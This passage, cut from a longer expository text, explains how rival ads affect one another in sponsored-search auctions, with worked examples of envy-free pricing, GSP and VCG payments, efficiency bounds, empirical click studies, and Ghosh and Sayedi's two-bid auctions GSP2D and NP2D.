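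Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, with this rule, if an advertiser raises its bid and the other bids stay the same, its ad never moves down and gets at least as many clicks as before. This isn't obvious, because a bid can change which other ads appear. They consider the result important because many advertisers don't know exactly what a click is worth to them and bid more when they want a better slot.

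### Which click count belongs in the envy test

In the example with Y and X, the top slot gets one click per user. The second slot gets 0.8 clicks when Y is above it but 0.5 when X is. If Y is on top and considers whether it would prefer X's slot, that slot currently gets 0.8 clicks, but only because Y is above it. If the two swapped, Y would get 0.5 clicks there.

In this example, the second slot is free and the advertiser in the top slot pays a fixed amount per user. The table shows the prices at which neither advertiser envies the other, first using the current click count and then using the count after they swap slots.

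| Page | Clicks that the top advertiser expects in the second slot | Top advertiser is content if it pays | Second advertiser is content if the top slot costs | Prices that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y above X | 0.8 (today's count) | at most $0.60 | at least $0.80 | none |
| Y above X | 0.5 (after a swap) | at most $1.50 | at least $0.80 | $0.80 to $1.50 |
| X above Y | 0.5 (today's count) | at most $2.00 | at least $1.50 | $1.50 to $2.00 |
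| X above Y | 0.8 (after a swap) | at most $0.80 | at least $1.50 | none |

With today's count, the envy test rejects the efficient page at every price and accepts the inefficient one. With the count after a swap, it gives the right answer both times. The general reason is the same cancellation as in the standard model. Suppose Y is above X and neither wants to swap, where P₁ and P₂ are the total payments for the two slots:

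e_Y − P₁ ≥ q_X e_Y − P₂

q_Y e_X − P₂ ≥ e_X − P₁

Adding the two lines gives e_Y + q_Y e_X ≥ e_X + q_X e_Y, which is the condition for Y to belong above X. So if no advertiser on the page wants to swap with its neighbour, and they all count clicks correctly, the ads are in the efficient order.

Even with correct counts, the comparison can still fail when choosing which ads to show. In the example with three ads and two slots, the efficient page shows ad 1 above ad 2 and leaves out ad 3. If ad 3 replaced ad 2, it would earn 0.75 × 0.85 = $0.6375 per user, so the second slot must cost at least that much to keep ad 3's advertiser from envying ad 2's. Ad 2 earns $1.50 in the second slot and would earn $2 in the top slot, so the top slot must cost at least $0.50 more than the second, or at least $1.1375. But ad 1 earns only $1 in the top slot, so no pair of slot prices works.

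The VCG payments are $0.95 for ad 1 and $0.65 for ad 2. Both advertisers make a profit, but ad 2 makes $0.85 in its own slot and would make $1.05 in ad 1's slot at ad 1's price. As in the hotel example, no slot prices support the efficient page, although here each advertiser's value per click stays the same and the platform knows every effect that one ad has on another.

### GSP with weights that count readers

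The usual quality weights account for how often readers click an ad but not for how often they stop after it. An alternative is to rank the ads by bid times p / (1 − q), which equals the adjusted value when the bid is truthful. Thompson and Leyton-Brown say that Gomes, Immorlica and Markakis had already proposed this weighting. *Do Externalities Degrade GSP's Efficiency?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2012) studies how GSP performs with such weights when the page has room for every ad.

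Call the bid times the weight the ad's score. As usual, a winner pays the lowest bid per click that keeps its slot, which here is the next ad's score times (1 − q) / p. Since the ad gets p clicks per look, it pays (1 − q) times the next score per look. In other words, it pays the next ad's score for every user who stops at it. It also earns its adjusted value, on average, for every such user. Its payoff is therefore

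(users who stop at the ad) × (its adjusted value − the next ad's score)

Under VCG, an advertiser pays for the harm its ad does to other advertisers. Without the ad, the users who stop at it would read on, and the ads below would earn as much from them as from any other user who reaches the next ad. So VCG also charges a price per stopped user, equal to the combined value of the ads below per user who reaches the next ad. GSP gives the VCG outcome if each advertiser's score equals the combined value of its own ad and all the ads below, per user who reaches its ad.

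Advertisers can reach these scores without overbidding. The value of the list from ad j down is a weighted average of j's adjusted value, with weight 1 − qⱼ, and the value of the list below j, with weight qⱼ. Ad j has a higher adjusted value than any ad below it, so this average lies between the value of the list below j and j's adjusted value. Therefore no score exceeds the advertiser's adjusted value, and the scores fall from the top of the page to the bottom, as the ranking requires.

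They also form an equilibrium. Let aᵢ and aⱼ be the adjusted values of ad i and ad j just below it, let T be the value of the list from j down, and let T′ be the value of the list below j. Ad i makes aᵢ − T for each user who now stops at it. If it moved below j, only a share qⱼ of those users would reach it, so it would make qⱼ(aᵢ − T′) instead. Because T = (1 − qⱼ)aⱼ + qⱼT′, the move costs it (1 − qⱼ)(aᵢ − aⱼ), which is never negative. Applying the same calculation one place at a time shows that ad i would not gain by moving further down, and it would not gain by moving up for the same reason.

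In the example, Y's weight is 1 / 0.2 = 5 and X's is 1 / 0.5 = 2. X is last, so its score should be $4, which requires a bid of $2. Y then pays 4 / 5 = $0.80 per click. This is Y's VCG payment, because Y takes 0.2 clicks worth $4 each away from X. If X bid its true value of $4 instead, Y would pay $1.60 and make $1.40. Y would do better to drop below X, where it would pay nothing and make $1.50.

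### Why every equilibrium keeps a quarter of the value

Other equilibria can be worse, but Roughgarden and Tardos also prove that, with these weights and room for every ad, every equilibrium in which nobody overbids has at least a quarter of the efficient outcome's total value, so the price of anarchy is at most 4. The proof considers just one alternative for each advertiser, bidding half its value.

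Let W be the equilibrium's total value per user, and take an advertiser with adjusted value a. If it bid half its value, its score would be a/2, and the other ads with scores of at least a/2 would be above it. Let r be the share of users who read past all of them.

1. With the lower bid, the advertiser would stop (1 − q)r users and pay at most a/2 for each, so it would make at least (1 − q)r × a/2. It does not gain by changing its bid, so its equilibrium payoff is at least this much.
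2. In the equilibrium, at least a share 1 − r of the users stop at ads with scores of a/2 or more. Nobody overbids, so those ads also have adjusted values of a/2 or more, and W is at least (1 − r) × a/2.
3. Let m be the share of users who would stop at this advertiser's ad on the efficient page. It contributes m × a to the efficient page's value. Half of that is mr × a/2 + m(1 − r) × a/2. The first term is at most the advertiser's equilibrium payoff, because m cannot exceed 1 − q. The second term is at most mW.
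4. Now add up over all advertisers. The payoffs add up to at most W, because payments are not negative. The shares m add up to at most 1, because each user stops at most once. So half of the efficient page's value is at most 2W.

The argument depends only on what an advertiser would get by changing its own bid, which the auction rules determine. Ads that still outscore the advertiser's ad stay above it, and ads that it overtakes move below it, where they can't affect its clicks. The argument uses no envy condition and doesn't assume that advertisers try to raise their rivals' payments or fear retaliation, so the bound holds even for equilibria that fail an envy test.

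With only k slots, the guarantee is weaker. An advertiser that bids half its value may now drop off the page altogether, because k other ads outscore it. In that case every ad on the equilibrium page has an adjusted value of at least a/2, but some users read past all k ads without stopping at any. If L is the share of users who do so, W is at least (1 − L) × a/2. Adding up as before gives

efficient value ≤ (2 + 2 / (1 − L)) × W

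The bound is close to 4 if few users reach the end of the page. It is 6 if half of them do, and it grows without limit as L approaches 1. Any bound for these weights must depend on L in a similar way. Suppose two ads compete for a single slot. One is worth $0.01 per look, and 99.9% of users read on after seeing it. The other is worth $1 per look, and half of users read on. Their adjusted values are $10 and $2, so the $0.01 ad wins if both bid truthfully. The $1 ad can't win without bidding more than its value, and the page loses 99% of its possible value. The usual weights would have picked the $1 ad.

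### Ordinary GSP and slots that differ

Giotis and Karlin (2008), in *On the Equilibria and Efficiency of the GSP Mechanism in Keyword Auctions*, studied GSP without the special weights, in a model where the chance that a user reads on depends on the slot as well as the ad. Farina and Gatti (2017), in *Adopting the Cascade Model in Ad Auctions*, report that Giotis and Karlin found that, with k slots, the worst equilibrium may have only 1/k of the efficient value if nobody overbids and can be arbitrarily bad if advertisers overbid. Thompson and Leyton-Brown report the same 1/k and add that even the best equilibrium may have as little as 2/k. They also note that the example that gives 1/k works even when the slots are all the same, so it applies to the plain cascade model too.

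Ordinary GSP can lose this much when an ad that stops users from reading on gets the top slot. Suppose five ads compete for five slots and users click every ad they see. One advertiser values a click at $1.01, and no user reads on after its ad. The other four value a click at $1, and every user reads on after theirs. The first advertiser bids $1.01 and the others bid nothing. The first gets the top slot for free and the others get no clicks, but to move above it they would have to pay $1.01 for each click worth $1. The page is worth $1.01 per user. With the first ad at the bottom, it would be worth $5.01, almost five times as much. Thompson and Leyton-Brown quote a price of anarchy of 4 for ordinary GSP, but this example exceeds it because the bound requires the weights p / (1 − q). With those weights, the other ads could overtake the first ad for a tiny price per click.

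An envy test would also rule out this equilibrium, since every advertiser below would like the top slot for free. But the three-ad example shows that a page with too few slots may have no envy-free prices, so the test can't be used in general to rule out bad equilibria.

The efficient page is also harder to find when slots differ in more than the ads above them. Farina and Gatti say that researchers generally believe there is no fast exact method, though nobody has proved it. One exact algorithm works in real time with up to 40 ads, but an actual auction may have thousands.

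If a platform settles for a nearly efficient page, VCG payments may no longer make truthful bidding the best strategy. They still do if the algorithm always finds the best page within a fixed set of pages that doesn't depend on the bids. Farina and Gatti design a fast algorithm that does this. On data from Yahoo with up to ten slots, it found pages with 99.2% of the best value on average and took about five milliseconds. Its worst-case guarantee can't be higher than half the best value, and they conjecture that it always achieves at least half.

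Their paper also considers a platform that switches to VCG but keeps the standard click model. If users actually follow the cascade model with differing slots, the auction may have no Nash equilibrium, and the loss of value can be arbitrarily large. VCG is truthful only if the platform computes the harm each ad does from an accurate model of its users.

### Computed equilibria

Bounds describe the worst possible auction, and typical auctions may be much better. Thompson and Leyton-Brown's simulations included the cascade model, a version in which slots also differ, and a more general version in which the effect on an ad can differ for each set of ads above it. Like the bounds, the simulations excluded bids above an advertiser's value.

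In the cascade model, ordinary GSP always achieved more than 50% of the efficient value, and almost always more than 80%, although a loss of 80% is possible with five slots. The best equilibria achieved about 95% or more on average, but in a few auctions even the best one achieved only around 60%. When slots also differed, a few auctions again fell to about 60%, but many were efficient even in their worst equilibrium. The authors attribute this efficiency to the top slot, which often carried most of the page's value in that model. When it did, putting the ads below it in the wrong order lost little value.

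The weights p / (1 − q) made the equilibria much more efficient but noticeably reduced revenue. Gomes and colleagues had shown that this version of GSP has an equilibrium with the highest revenue of any auction that always fills every slot. But that equilibrium may require advertisers to overbid, and the simulations excluded such bids. In the cascade model, ordinary GSP earned at least 2.5 times as much revenue in its best equilibrium as in its worst, so a platform could hardly predict from the model how changing the weights would affect its revenue.

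Two features of the simulations favour GSP. There were as many slots as advertisers, so the auction never had to choose which ads to leave out. Thompson and Leyton-Brown also used a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 for the chance that a user reads on after each ad, although they drew some of the advertisers' values from distributions that other researchers had fitted to real data. With uniform chances, only about 3% of users on average would read past five ads, and extreme pairings like the one in the five-ad example are rare. Click data is needed to measure how much real ads affect clicks on the ads below them.

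### When advertisers don't know each other's values

All these equilibria assume that advertisers know each other's values. Part of the half-value argument still works without that assumption. An advertiser only needs to know its own value to bid half of it, so each step of the proof still holds on average over the others' possible values, and so does the bound of 4. The corresponding bound for the standard model, from Caragiannis and colleagues, is 2.927.

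A bound is of little use if no equilibrium exists. *Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Generalized Second Price Auctions with Allocative Externalities* (Lu and Riis, 2016) studies GSP with private values when ads differ in how likely they are to match what the user wants, so the clicks in each slot depend on which ads win. It shows that for common types of value distributions and match rates, there is an efficient equilibrium in which all advertisers follow the same bidding rule. Gomes and Sweeney (2014) had found that an efficient equilibrium may not exist in a similar model with fixed click rates. In Lu and Riis's model, one fails to exist only under strong assumptions. Letting clicks depend on the other ads can therefore make an efficient equilibrium more likely to exist, even though it makes the envy test harder to apply.

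## What click data show about ads affecting one another

In the cascade model, an ad loses clicks only to the ads above it, and the loss depends on how many users read on after each ad. Researchers with access to a platform's records can estimate the loss by fitting a model of user behaviour to past pages and clicks, or by changing the page at random for some users and comparing the results. The random changes matter because platforms show more and stronger ads for queries from people who are ready to buy, so past records can make rival ads seem to bring an ad more clicks when the extra clicks come from the users' readiness to buy.

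### Adding ads to an app store's results

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a 66-day experiment with about five million users of an Android app store. The store runs a GSP auction but charges advertisers per install instead of per click. Half of the users still saw one ad above the ordinary results. Each of the others saw a fixed number of ads, from two to six, on every search.

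The table shows results for all users and for two groups of queries. To form the groups, the researchers took the 10,000 queries with the most ad installs and ranked them by how often the ad led to an install when it was the only ad shown. To protect the store's privacy, they multiplied all revenue figures by an undisclosed number, so only the ratios between those figures are meaningful.

| Ads shown | Revenue per user | Installs per user, from ads and ordinary results | Revenue per search, third of queries with the weakest ads | Revenue per search, third with the strongest ads |
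|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 62.7 |
| 2 | 41.6 | 3.15 | 2.94 | 76.9 |
| 3 | 44.5 | 3.13 | 2.75 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 46.4 | 3.10 | 2.86 | 88.2 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 3.06 | 3.19 | 91.7 |
| 6 | 51.2 | 3.03 | 3.11 | 95.6 |

Showing six ads earned 43% more than showing one, while installs fell by 5%. Neither number isolates the effect of ads on each other, because extra ads also push down the ordinary results, and lower slots would earn less than the top one even if ads didn't affect one another.

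Queries with weak ads earned 18% less per search with three ads than with one. Under GSP, the runner-up's bid sets the price of the top ad whether or not the runner-up appears on the page. So as long as the same bids applied to all users, the top ad's price per install did not change. The second and third ads can only have added revenue, so the top ad must have lost at least 18% of its paid installs per search. The margin of error is wide, from about 7% to 30%, and users who saw three ads searched 3% more often, which explains a small part of the fall in revenue per search. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan suggest that poor ads draw attention away from the top one. Revenue per search was also clearly lower with four ads than with one, but with five or six the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

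These queries are common. They account for 47% of the store's searches, though only 19% of its ad revenue.

### More rivals and more clicks

An earlier experiment found the opposite effect on clicks. In *Northern exposure*, Reiley, Li and Lewis (2010) varied the number of ads above the ordinary results (known as north ads) on Yahoo's search pages. The top ad's click-through rate tended to rise when more rival ads appeared below it, although the researchers had expected rivals to take clicks from it.

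The cascade model can't produce this result, because in that model ads further down have no effect on the top one. One possible explanation is that extra ads push the ordinary results down the page, so some users who would have clicked an ordinary result click the top ad instead. Other evidence shows that clicks move between ads and ordinary results. Edelman and Lai (2016), in *Design of Search Engine Services*, studied similar searches for which Google did or did not show its own Flight Search box. The box raised clicks on ads by more than half, and ordinary results lost about as many clicks as the ads gained.

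The Yahoo and app store experiments don't necessarily conflict, because Yahoo measured clicks and the app store measured paid installs. An extra ad could bring the top ad more visits but fewer sales. Still, the experiments show that a platform can't assume that an extra ad will help the top ad or that it will hurt it.

Observational data from one retailer suggest that the effect can also be close to zero. *Data-Driven Robust Inventory Planning and Advertising under Product Return* (2026) compares a product's weekly clicks with the number of other products the retailer advertised that week, over 571 product-weeks. One more advertised product changed clicks by between −2.3% and +1.4%. However, the products may rarely have appeared on the same page, so this is weak evidence about ads shown together.

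### Do users read from the top?

Gomes, Immorlica and Markakis (2009), in *Externalities in Keyword Auctions*, tested a version of top-down reading on records from Microsoft's search engine, then called Live Search. In their model, users go down the list and decide at each slot whether to click, a decision that can depend on their earlier clicks and the competing links. The researchers found that other ads had statistically significant effects, large enough to matter economically. According to Cavallo and Wilkens, the data covered three prominent keywords, and the model fitted the clicks better than the standard one. Three keywords are too few to say how strong the effect is on a typical page.

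Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, changed the order of the ordinary results on a major search engine to observe clicks on the same result in different positions. They compared four explanations for why higher results get more clicks. A simple cascade model, in which users read down the list and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result, best explained clicks in the first few positions. Models in which attention just decays with position fitted poorly.

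That cascade allows each user at most one click, so it can't describe people who click several ads. Jeziorski and Segal studied such behaviour in Microsoft's data in *What Makes them Click* (2010; revised version published 2015). Fershtman and Pavan (2026) summarise that paper's findings in *Non-Sequential-Non-Cascading Clicking in Online Consumer Search*. About half of searchers don't click ads in the order shown. Among users who click more than once, over half click a higher ad after a lower one. An ad's click-through rate also depends on the ads below it.

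Fershtman and Pavan explain this with a model in which the user still reads the ads from the top down but can click them in any order. At each step the user chooses the most valuable of three options: clicking an ad already read, reading the next one, or buying the best product found so far. For example, suppose clicking the top ad scores 5 and reading the second scores 6. The user reads the second ad before clicking anything. If the second ad looks promising and clicking it scores 8, the user clicks it and returns to the top ad only if the product disappoints. If clicking the second ad scores 3 and reading the third scores 4, the user clicks the top ad straight away. A better ad in the second slot therefore reduces clicks on the top ad.

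This undermines the ranking by vᵢpᵢ / (1 − qᵢ), which is efficient only if lower ads don't affect those above them. In Fershtman and Pavan's model, the value of a click also varies by slot, and GSP can produce an inefficient order even in the clock auction that Edelman and colleagues used to select an equilibrium.

### How large the effects are

Jeziorski and Segal estimated how users choose among ads, then used the model to predict clicks on pages that the search engine never showed. In the 2010 version of their paper, users would click 40% more if each ad faced no competition, and in the 2015 version, 51% more. So, averaged over all the ads on a page, ads lose about 29% to 34% of the clicks they would get without competition. The gap between the versions gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the model.

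Simonov and Hill (2018) used a large randomised allocation of ads on Bing to measure how competitors' ads affect a brand's traffic when users search for the brand's name. Competitors take 1–3% of the brand's traffic when its own ad is on top and 6–20% when a competitor's ad is on top. Users who type a brand's name mostly know where they want to go, so competitors probably take a larger share on generic queries such as "hotel".

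An effect that reduces every ad's clicks by the same percentage can still change which order is best. Hummel and McAfee (2014), in *Position Auctions with Externalities and Brand Effects*, work this out for a formula in which the chance of a click on the ad in slot i is

pᵢ = νnᵢqᵢ / (1 + λ(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …))

Here nᵢ is the quality of the slot, qᵢ is the quality of the ad in it, and λ sets how much ads reduce one another's clicks. The constant ν only corrects the average. When λ = 0, this is the standard model. Otherwise, a better ad in any slot lowers the clicks on all the other ads.

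They prove that swapping two ads raises total value exactly when the lower ad has the higher score

q(b − λS)

where b is the bid and S is the page's current total value, with ν set to 1. The deduction λS is the value that other ads lose, through lost clicks, for each click this ad draws. If bids are all equal, the order is the same as in the standard model. Otherwise the correction favours ads with high bids and few clicks over ads with low bids and many clicks, because the latter take more from the rest of the page for the same revenue.

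Suppose clicks would be 51% higher without the denominator, which is only a rough way to apply Jeziorski and Segal's estimate to a different model. The deduction is then 0.51 / 1.51, or about a third, of the click-weighted average bid on the page. Suppose also that two ads compete for two slots, and the second slot gets half as many clicks as the first. One advertiser bids $2 and has a quality of 11%, and the other bids $4 and has a quality of 5%.

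| Ad on top | Value per 1,000 searches without externalities | Value per 1,000 searches with externalities |
|---|---|---|
| $2 bid, 11% quality | $320 | $212 |
| $4 bid, 5% quality | $310 | $222 |

The standard ranking puts the $2 ad on top, which loses about 5% of the attainable value. With a deduction of $0.80, the $2 ad belongs on top only if its ordinary score, bid times quality, is at least a third higher than the other's, and here it is 10% higher. So an effect of the size Jeziorski and Segal found would reorder ads whose scores are fairly close and whose bids differ a lot, but would leave many other pages unchanged.

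Accounting for how ads affect one another can change prices even when it doesn't change the order of the ads. Hummel and McAfee prove that an advertiser's price per click then rises if its ad has a higher quality than the one below it, and falls if it has a lower quality.

Jeziorski and Segal's simulations suggest larger gains and losses when the search engine does more than sort ads by a score. In the 2010 version, choosing the placement that maximises clicks would raise clicks by 10.1%. A search engine that used a sophisticated matching policy based on a model that ignored externalities could lose up to 16% of total welfare. In the 2015 version, the best matching of ads to slots raises welfare by 27%, but this includes gains from matching that are unrelated to externalities.

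All of these calculations assume that ads take clicks from each other. Hummel and McAfee make this an axiom of their model, and in their formula adding an ad to an empty slot always reduces clicks on the other ads. The Yahoo experiment contradicts this for the top ad, so a platform that used the formula on such pages would make the wrong correction.

### What a platform can observe

A platform sees which ads it showed, in what order, and which ones users clicked. To check whether ad Y would gain by swapping places with ad X, it needs clicks for both orders, so it has to show both. Ten advertisers can fill four slots in 5,040 ways, too many to try for each query, so researchers fit models that predict clicks on pages that were never shown.

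A platform that controls only the number of ads has far fewer options to try. After their experiment, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan deployed a rule that shows one to six ads for each query, depending on recent revenue and installs for that query. Over 22 days, it earned as much as always showing five ads and produced about 3% more installs. A platform can use the rule without knowing why an extra ad helps or hurts, but GSP still chooses the ads, so the rule can't keep one harmful rival off the page.

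Click records don't reveal value externalities, such as the harm that the cheaper hotel B does to hotel A. Suppose a booking is worth $100 to A, and 100 clicks bring A 10 bookings without B on the page and 4 with B. B's presence then lowers the value of a click to A from $10 to $4, but the click count is the same. A platform that counts bookings, as the app store counts installs, would see this harm, but it wouldn't see that A had to cut its room price to compete.

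Even without sales data, a platform can learn something about a click's value from how quickly the user returns. Simonov and Hill found that 42.6% of users who clicked a competitor's ad after searching for a brand returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with 3.6–6% of those who clicked the brand's own link. They attribute 14.8 percentage points to the kind of user who clicks such ads and 27.8 points to an effect consistent with confusion. The competitor also pays for these clicks, so a count of stolen clicks overstates what it gains. The count may also overstate what the brand loses, since a user who comes straight back can still click the brand's link.

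Advertisers have better data on sales, and these don't always show harm. *Do Organic Results Help or Hurt Sponsored Search Performance* uses data from an online retailer's ad campaign to measure the effect of competitors in the ordinary results. More competition there reduced clicks on the retailer's ads (a negative quantity externality) but made the remaining clicks more likely to end in a sale (a positive value externality), and revenue rose. This is the reverse of what the hotel fears. Perhaps users who still click after seeing the alternatives are more serious about buying. But the study covers only one retailer, and its competitors were ordinary listings, not ads.

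An advertiser usually can't measure how much its ads hurt other advertisers, because it doesn't see their sales. *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors* describes a rare case in which a firm ran an experiment with its search ads and then merged with its closest competitor, so researchers could combine the two firms' data. The ads had surprisingly little effect on the competitor, even in searches for the first firm's brand name, where the two were almost the only advertisers. Most platforms and researchers have no such data, so they would have to infer how much a rival's presence hurts an advertiser from what the advertiser is willing to bid to avoid it.

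## Advertisers who pay more to appear alone

If click records don't reveal how much rival ads hurt an advertiser, the platform can ask the advertiser. *Expressive Auctions for Externalities in Online Advertising* (Ghosh and Sayedi, 2010) proposes that advertisers also state the most they would pay per click if their ad were the only one on the page.

A click is worth the value of a conversion (a sale, booking or other action the advertiser wants) times the chance that the click leads to one. Rival ads can lower that chance, as hotel B's ad does for hotel A, which makes each click worth less.

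### Two values per advertiser

In Ghosh and Sayedi's model, advertiser i values a click at vᵢ if its ad appears alone and at v′ᵢ, which is never higher than vᵢ, if other ads appear too. The shared value v′ᵢ doesn't depend on how many other ads appear, so once a page has two ads, another can only add value. The page therefore shows either one ad or a full set. A lone ad gets at least as many clicks as the top ad on a shared page.

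GSP always fills the page, which can destroy almost all the value. Suppose every advertiser values a click at $1 if its ad appears alone and at one cent otherwise. No bid can get an ad shown alone, so everyone bids a cent. With ten slots, the page produces at most a tenth of the value that a single ad would. As the value of a click on a shared page falls towards zero, so does this fraction.

In the most general auction, each advertiser would state a value for every possible set of rivals shown with it. With 20 advertisers, that is 524,288 values each, and Ghosh and Sayedi doubt that advertisers, especially the less sophisticated ones, could work them out. Finding the page with the highest total value would also be too hard. Suppose each advertiser gets $1 from appearing unless one of its enemies is on the page, in which case it gets nothing. The best page is then the largest group of advertisers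 with no enemies among them. Finding that group is the independent set problem, which is hard to solve even approximately.

Advertisers could instead report one value for each possible number of other ads. Ghosh and Sayedi think two values, one for appearing alone and one for sharing the page, may work better when it matters who the others are. A full page probably includes an advertiser's worst competitors, so its shared value is its lowest. With only one other ad, the value would depend on which ad it was, so the advertiser wouldn't know what to report.

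The simpler language can lead to an inefficient page, as in the earlier hotel example, where the slots get 100 and 40 clicks. A's click is worth $10 beside the car rental firm C and $4 beside the cheaper hotel B, but A has to report one value for both cases. If it reports $4, the best shared page appears to be B above C, worth $800, while A alone is worth $1,000, so the auction would at best show A alone. The efficient page, with A above C, is worth $1,200.

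### GSP2D keeps the old auction for shared pages

Ghosh and Sayedi call their first auction GSP2D because its bids are two-dimensional. When it shows several ads, it ranks and charges them the same way as ordinary GSP.

1. Each advertiser bids one amount per click for appearing alone and another for sharing the page.
2. The auction adds up what ordinary GSP would collect from a shared page, which is the clicks in each slot times the next-highest shared bid.
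3. It multiplies the highest alone bid by the clicks that a lone ad gets. If the result is at least the sum from step 2, that advertiser gets the whole page. It pays the sum from step 2 or the second-highest alone bid times the same clicks, whichever is larger.
4. Otherwise, the auction runs ordinary GSP with the shared bids.

In the hotel example, suppose B and C each bid the same amount for both kinds of page. The shared bids are $6 from B, $5 from C and $4 from A, so GSP would collect 100 × $5 + 40 × $4 = $660. A's alone bid is worth 100 × $10 = $1,000, so A gets the page. A pays $660, which is more than the $600 that B's alone bid is worth.

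The highest shared bid, B's $6, does not enter the sum in step 2, so B can't force a shared page by raising its bid. If GSP2D instead compared A's $1,000 with the total of the shared bids, 100 × $6 + 40 × $5 = $800, B could bid $9, which would raise the total to $1,100 and bring about a shared page. Under the GSP price rule, B would still pay only C's $5 a click, so it would make $100 instead of nothing. An advertiser in B's position could always do this without paying more, and no one would ever appear alone.

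The rule's weakness is that an advertiser who wants the page to itself can lower the sum by reducing its own shared bid. Suppose a lone ad gets 100 clicks and a shared page has two slots with 99 clicks each. Three advertisers each value a click at $1, except that the first values it at $1.01 when shown alone. A shared page is worth $198, and ordinary GSP collects all of it because three equal bidders compete for two slots. Under GSP2D, the first advertiser bids nothing for sharing and a large amount for being alone. GSP would then collect only $99 from a shared page, so the first advertiser wins the whole page, pays the others' $100 bid for being alone, and makes $1. Revenue and total value both fall by almost half. In this example, no equilibrium has a shared page, because the first advertiser would make nothing on it.

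### NP2D charges for the kind of page as well as the slot

In the second auction, NP2D (NP for next price), every winner pays the least that would have kept its place. On a shared page, a winner's bid must beat the next ad's bid, and together with the other winners' bids it must beat the highest bid anyone else made to appear alone. The winner pays the smallest amount that meets both requirements.

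Ghosh and Sayedi give an example with two slots that each get as many clicks as a lone ad. One advertiser bids $10 to appear alone and nothing to share the page. A second bids $9 either way, and a third bids $2 either way. The shared bids total $11, which beats the $10 bid, so the second and third advertisers share the page. The second needs to bid $2 to stay above the third, but $8 to bring the shared total to $10, so it pays $8. The third pays $1 for the same reason, and revenue is $9.

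If the $2 bidder raises its bid to $3, the $9 bidder needs to pay only $7 to keep the page shared. The other bidder still pays $1, so the higher bid reduces revenue to $8. A higher bid can also reduce revenue under VCG but not under GSP2D, and Ghosh and Sayedi think this could influence which auction a platform chooses.

If one ad wins the page under NP2D, it pays the highest total that the others' shared bids could reach, or the second-highest alone bid if that is larger. Its own shared bid does not affect the price, so Hotel A would pay $800 however little it bid for sharing. B could not use the trick from the previous section, because it would have to pay $8 a click to keep the page shared against A's $1,000, and a click is worth $6 to it. In the example with three advertisers who value a shared click at $1, the first would have to pay $198 to appear alone, which is worth $101 to it, so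 the page stays shared and the revenue stays at $198.

### Envy is tested only within a shared page

To choose among equilibria, Ghosh and Sayedi extend the envy test, but only to pages with several ads. Let θᵢ be the clicks in slot i as a fraction of the clicks that a lone ad gets, and let pᵢ be the price per click. A shared page is envy-free if, for all slots i and j,

θᵢ(v′ᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ θⱼ(v′ᵢ − pⱼ)

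where a losing bidder has a slot with no clicks. Since v′ᵢ doesn't depend on who else is on the page, it makes no difference whether i swaps with j or replaces it. The standard results therefore return. On an envy-free shared page, the ads are in order of their shared values, and if a shared page is efficient, this is the efficient one.

The test does not check whether an advertiser on a shared page would rather have the page to itself, and this matters for revenue. Suppose two slots get 100 and 99 clicks, and an ad shown alone gets 100. Advertiser 1 values a click at $3 on either kind of page. Advertiser 2 values it at $4 alone and $2 on a shared page. The efficient page shows advertiser 1 above advertiser 2, for a total value of $300 + $198 = $498. VCG charges advertiser 1 $202, because without it advertiser 2 would have a page worth $400 instead of a slot worth $198. Advertiser 2 pays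 nothing, because advertiser 1 gets $300 of value with or without it.

Under NP2D, suppose advertiser 1 bids $3 per click whether it shares the page or appears alone, while advertiser 2 bids 2 cents for sharing and 2.5 cents for being alone. Advertiser 1 gets the top slot for $2 in total, and advertiser 2 gets the lower slot for free. This is a Nash equilibrium, and neither advertiser envies the other. Advertiser 1 makes $298 and would make $297 in the lower slot for free, while advertiser 2 makes $198 and would make the same in the top slot for $2. The seller earns $2 instead of $202. In Ghosh and Sayedi's version of the example, the slots can be arbitrarily similar, so revenue can be arbitrarily close to zero, while VCG earns about $2 for every click on a lone ad.

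If advertiser 2 could have the whole page for the $2 the seller now earns from the page, it would make $398 instead of $198. At any price between $2 and $202, both advertiser 2 and the seller would be better off, so the outcome is not in the core. But NP2D would charge $300 for the whole page, which is what advertiser 1 bids, so bidding for it would not make advertiser 2 better off.

GSP2D doesn't let a shared page sell for so little. It shows several ads only if no advertiser's bid to appear alone exceeds the total it collects from the advertisers sharing the page, so if that total were only $2, advertiser 2 could take the whole page for about $2. The advertisers on an envy-free shared page in equilibrium must therefore together pay at least the VCG revenue.

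### What the auctions guarantee

The table gives the guarantees that Ghosh and Sayedi prove. VCG here means the version that takes both bids from each advertiser.

| Equilibrium outcome | GSP2D | NP2D |
|---|---|---|
| One ad wins although a shared page is efficient: total value | at least 1/3 of the efficient value | at least 1/2 of the efficient value |
| One ad wins: revenue | at least half of VCG's | at least VCG's |
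| Several ads win, as is efficient, without envy: total value | efficient | efficient |
| Several ads win, as is efficient, without envy: revenue | at least VCG's | possibly a tiny fraction of VCG's |

The bound of 1/2 has a short proof. Let v be what the page is worth to the lone winner of an NP2D auction. The winner pays at most v and at least what the losers would get from a shared page without it, so that shared page is worth at most v. Adding the winner to it would raise its value by at most v, so the efficient shared page is worth at most 2v.

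GSP2D's price also leaves out the loser with the highest shared bid. That advertiser could contribute up to v as well, so the efficient page is worth at most 3v.

Both proofs, like the revenue results for a single winner, assume that losing bidders bid at least their true values. They need this assumption because losers can fail to coordinate. Gupte, Krushevskaja and Muthukrishnan (2012), in *Analyses of Cardinal Auctions*, give an example for a similar auction, in which advertisers state the largest number of ads they will accept on the page. One advertiser would pay $100 to appear alone, and two others value a place at $75 each and will accept one other ad. If those two bid $1 each, the first advertiser wins. Neither loser gains by raising its own bid, because it would have to pay $99 or more for a place worth $75, although together they value the page at $150. Ghosh and Sayedi consider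 such equilibria unlikely because losers have nothing to lose by bidding higher. But each loser would also prefer that the other raise its bid and pay the extra amount.

When showing one ad alone is efficient, GSP2D has no equilibrium in which ads share the page. NP2D can have one, with an arbitrarily large loss of value, but only if an advertiser bids more for a shared slot than the slot is worth to it, which never benefits that advertiser. NP2D also always has an equilibrium that earns at least as much as VCG would if advertisers could bid only for shared slots, which is the revenue Ghosh and Sayedi expect from ordinary GSP. GSP2D has no such guarantee, as the fall from $198 to $100 shows.

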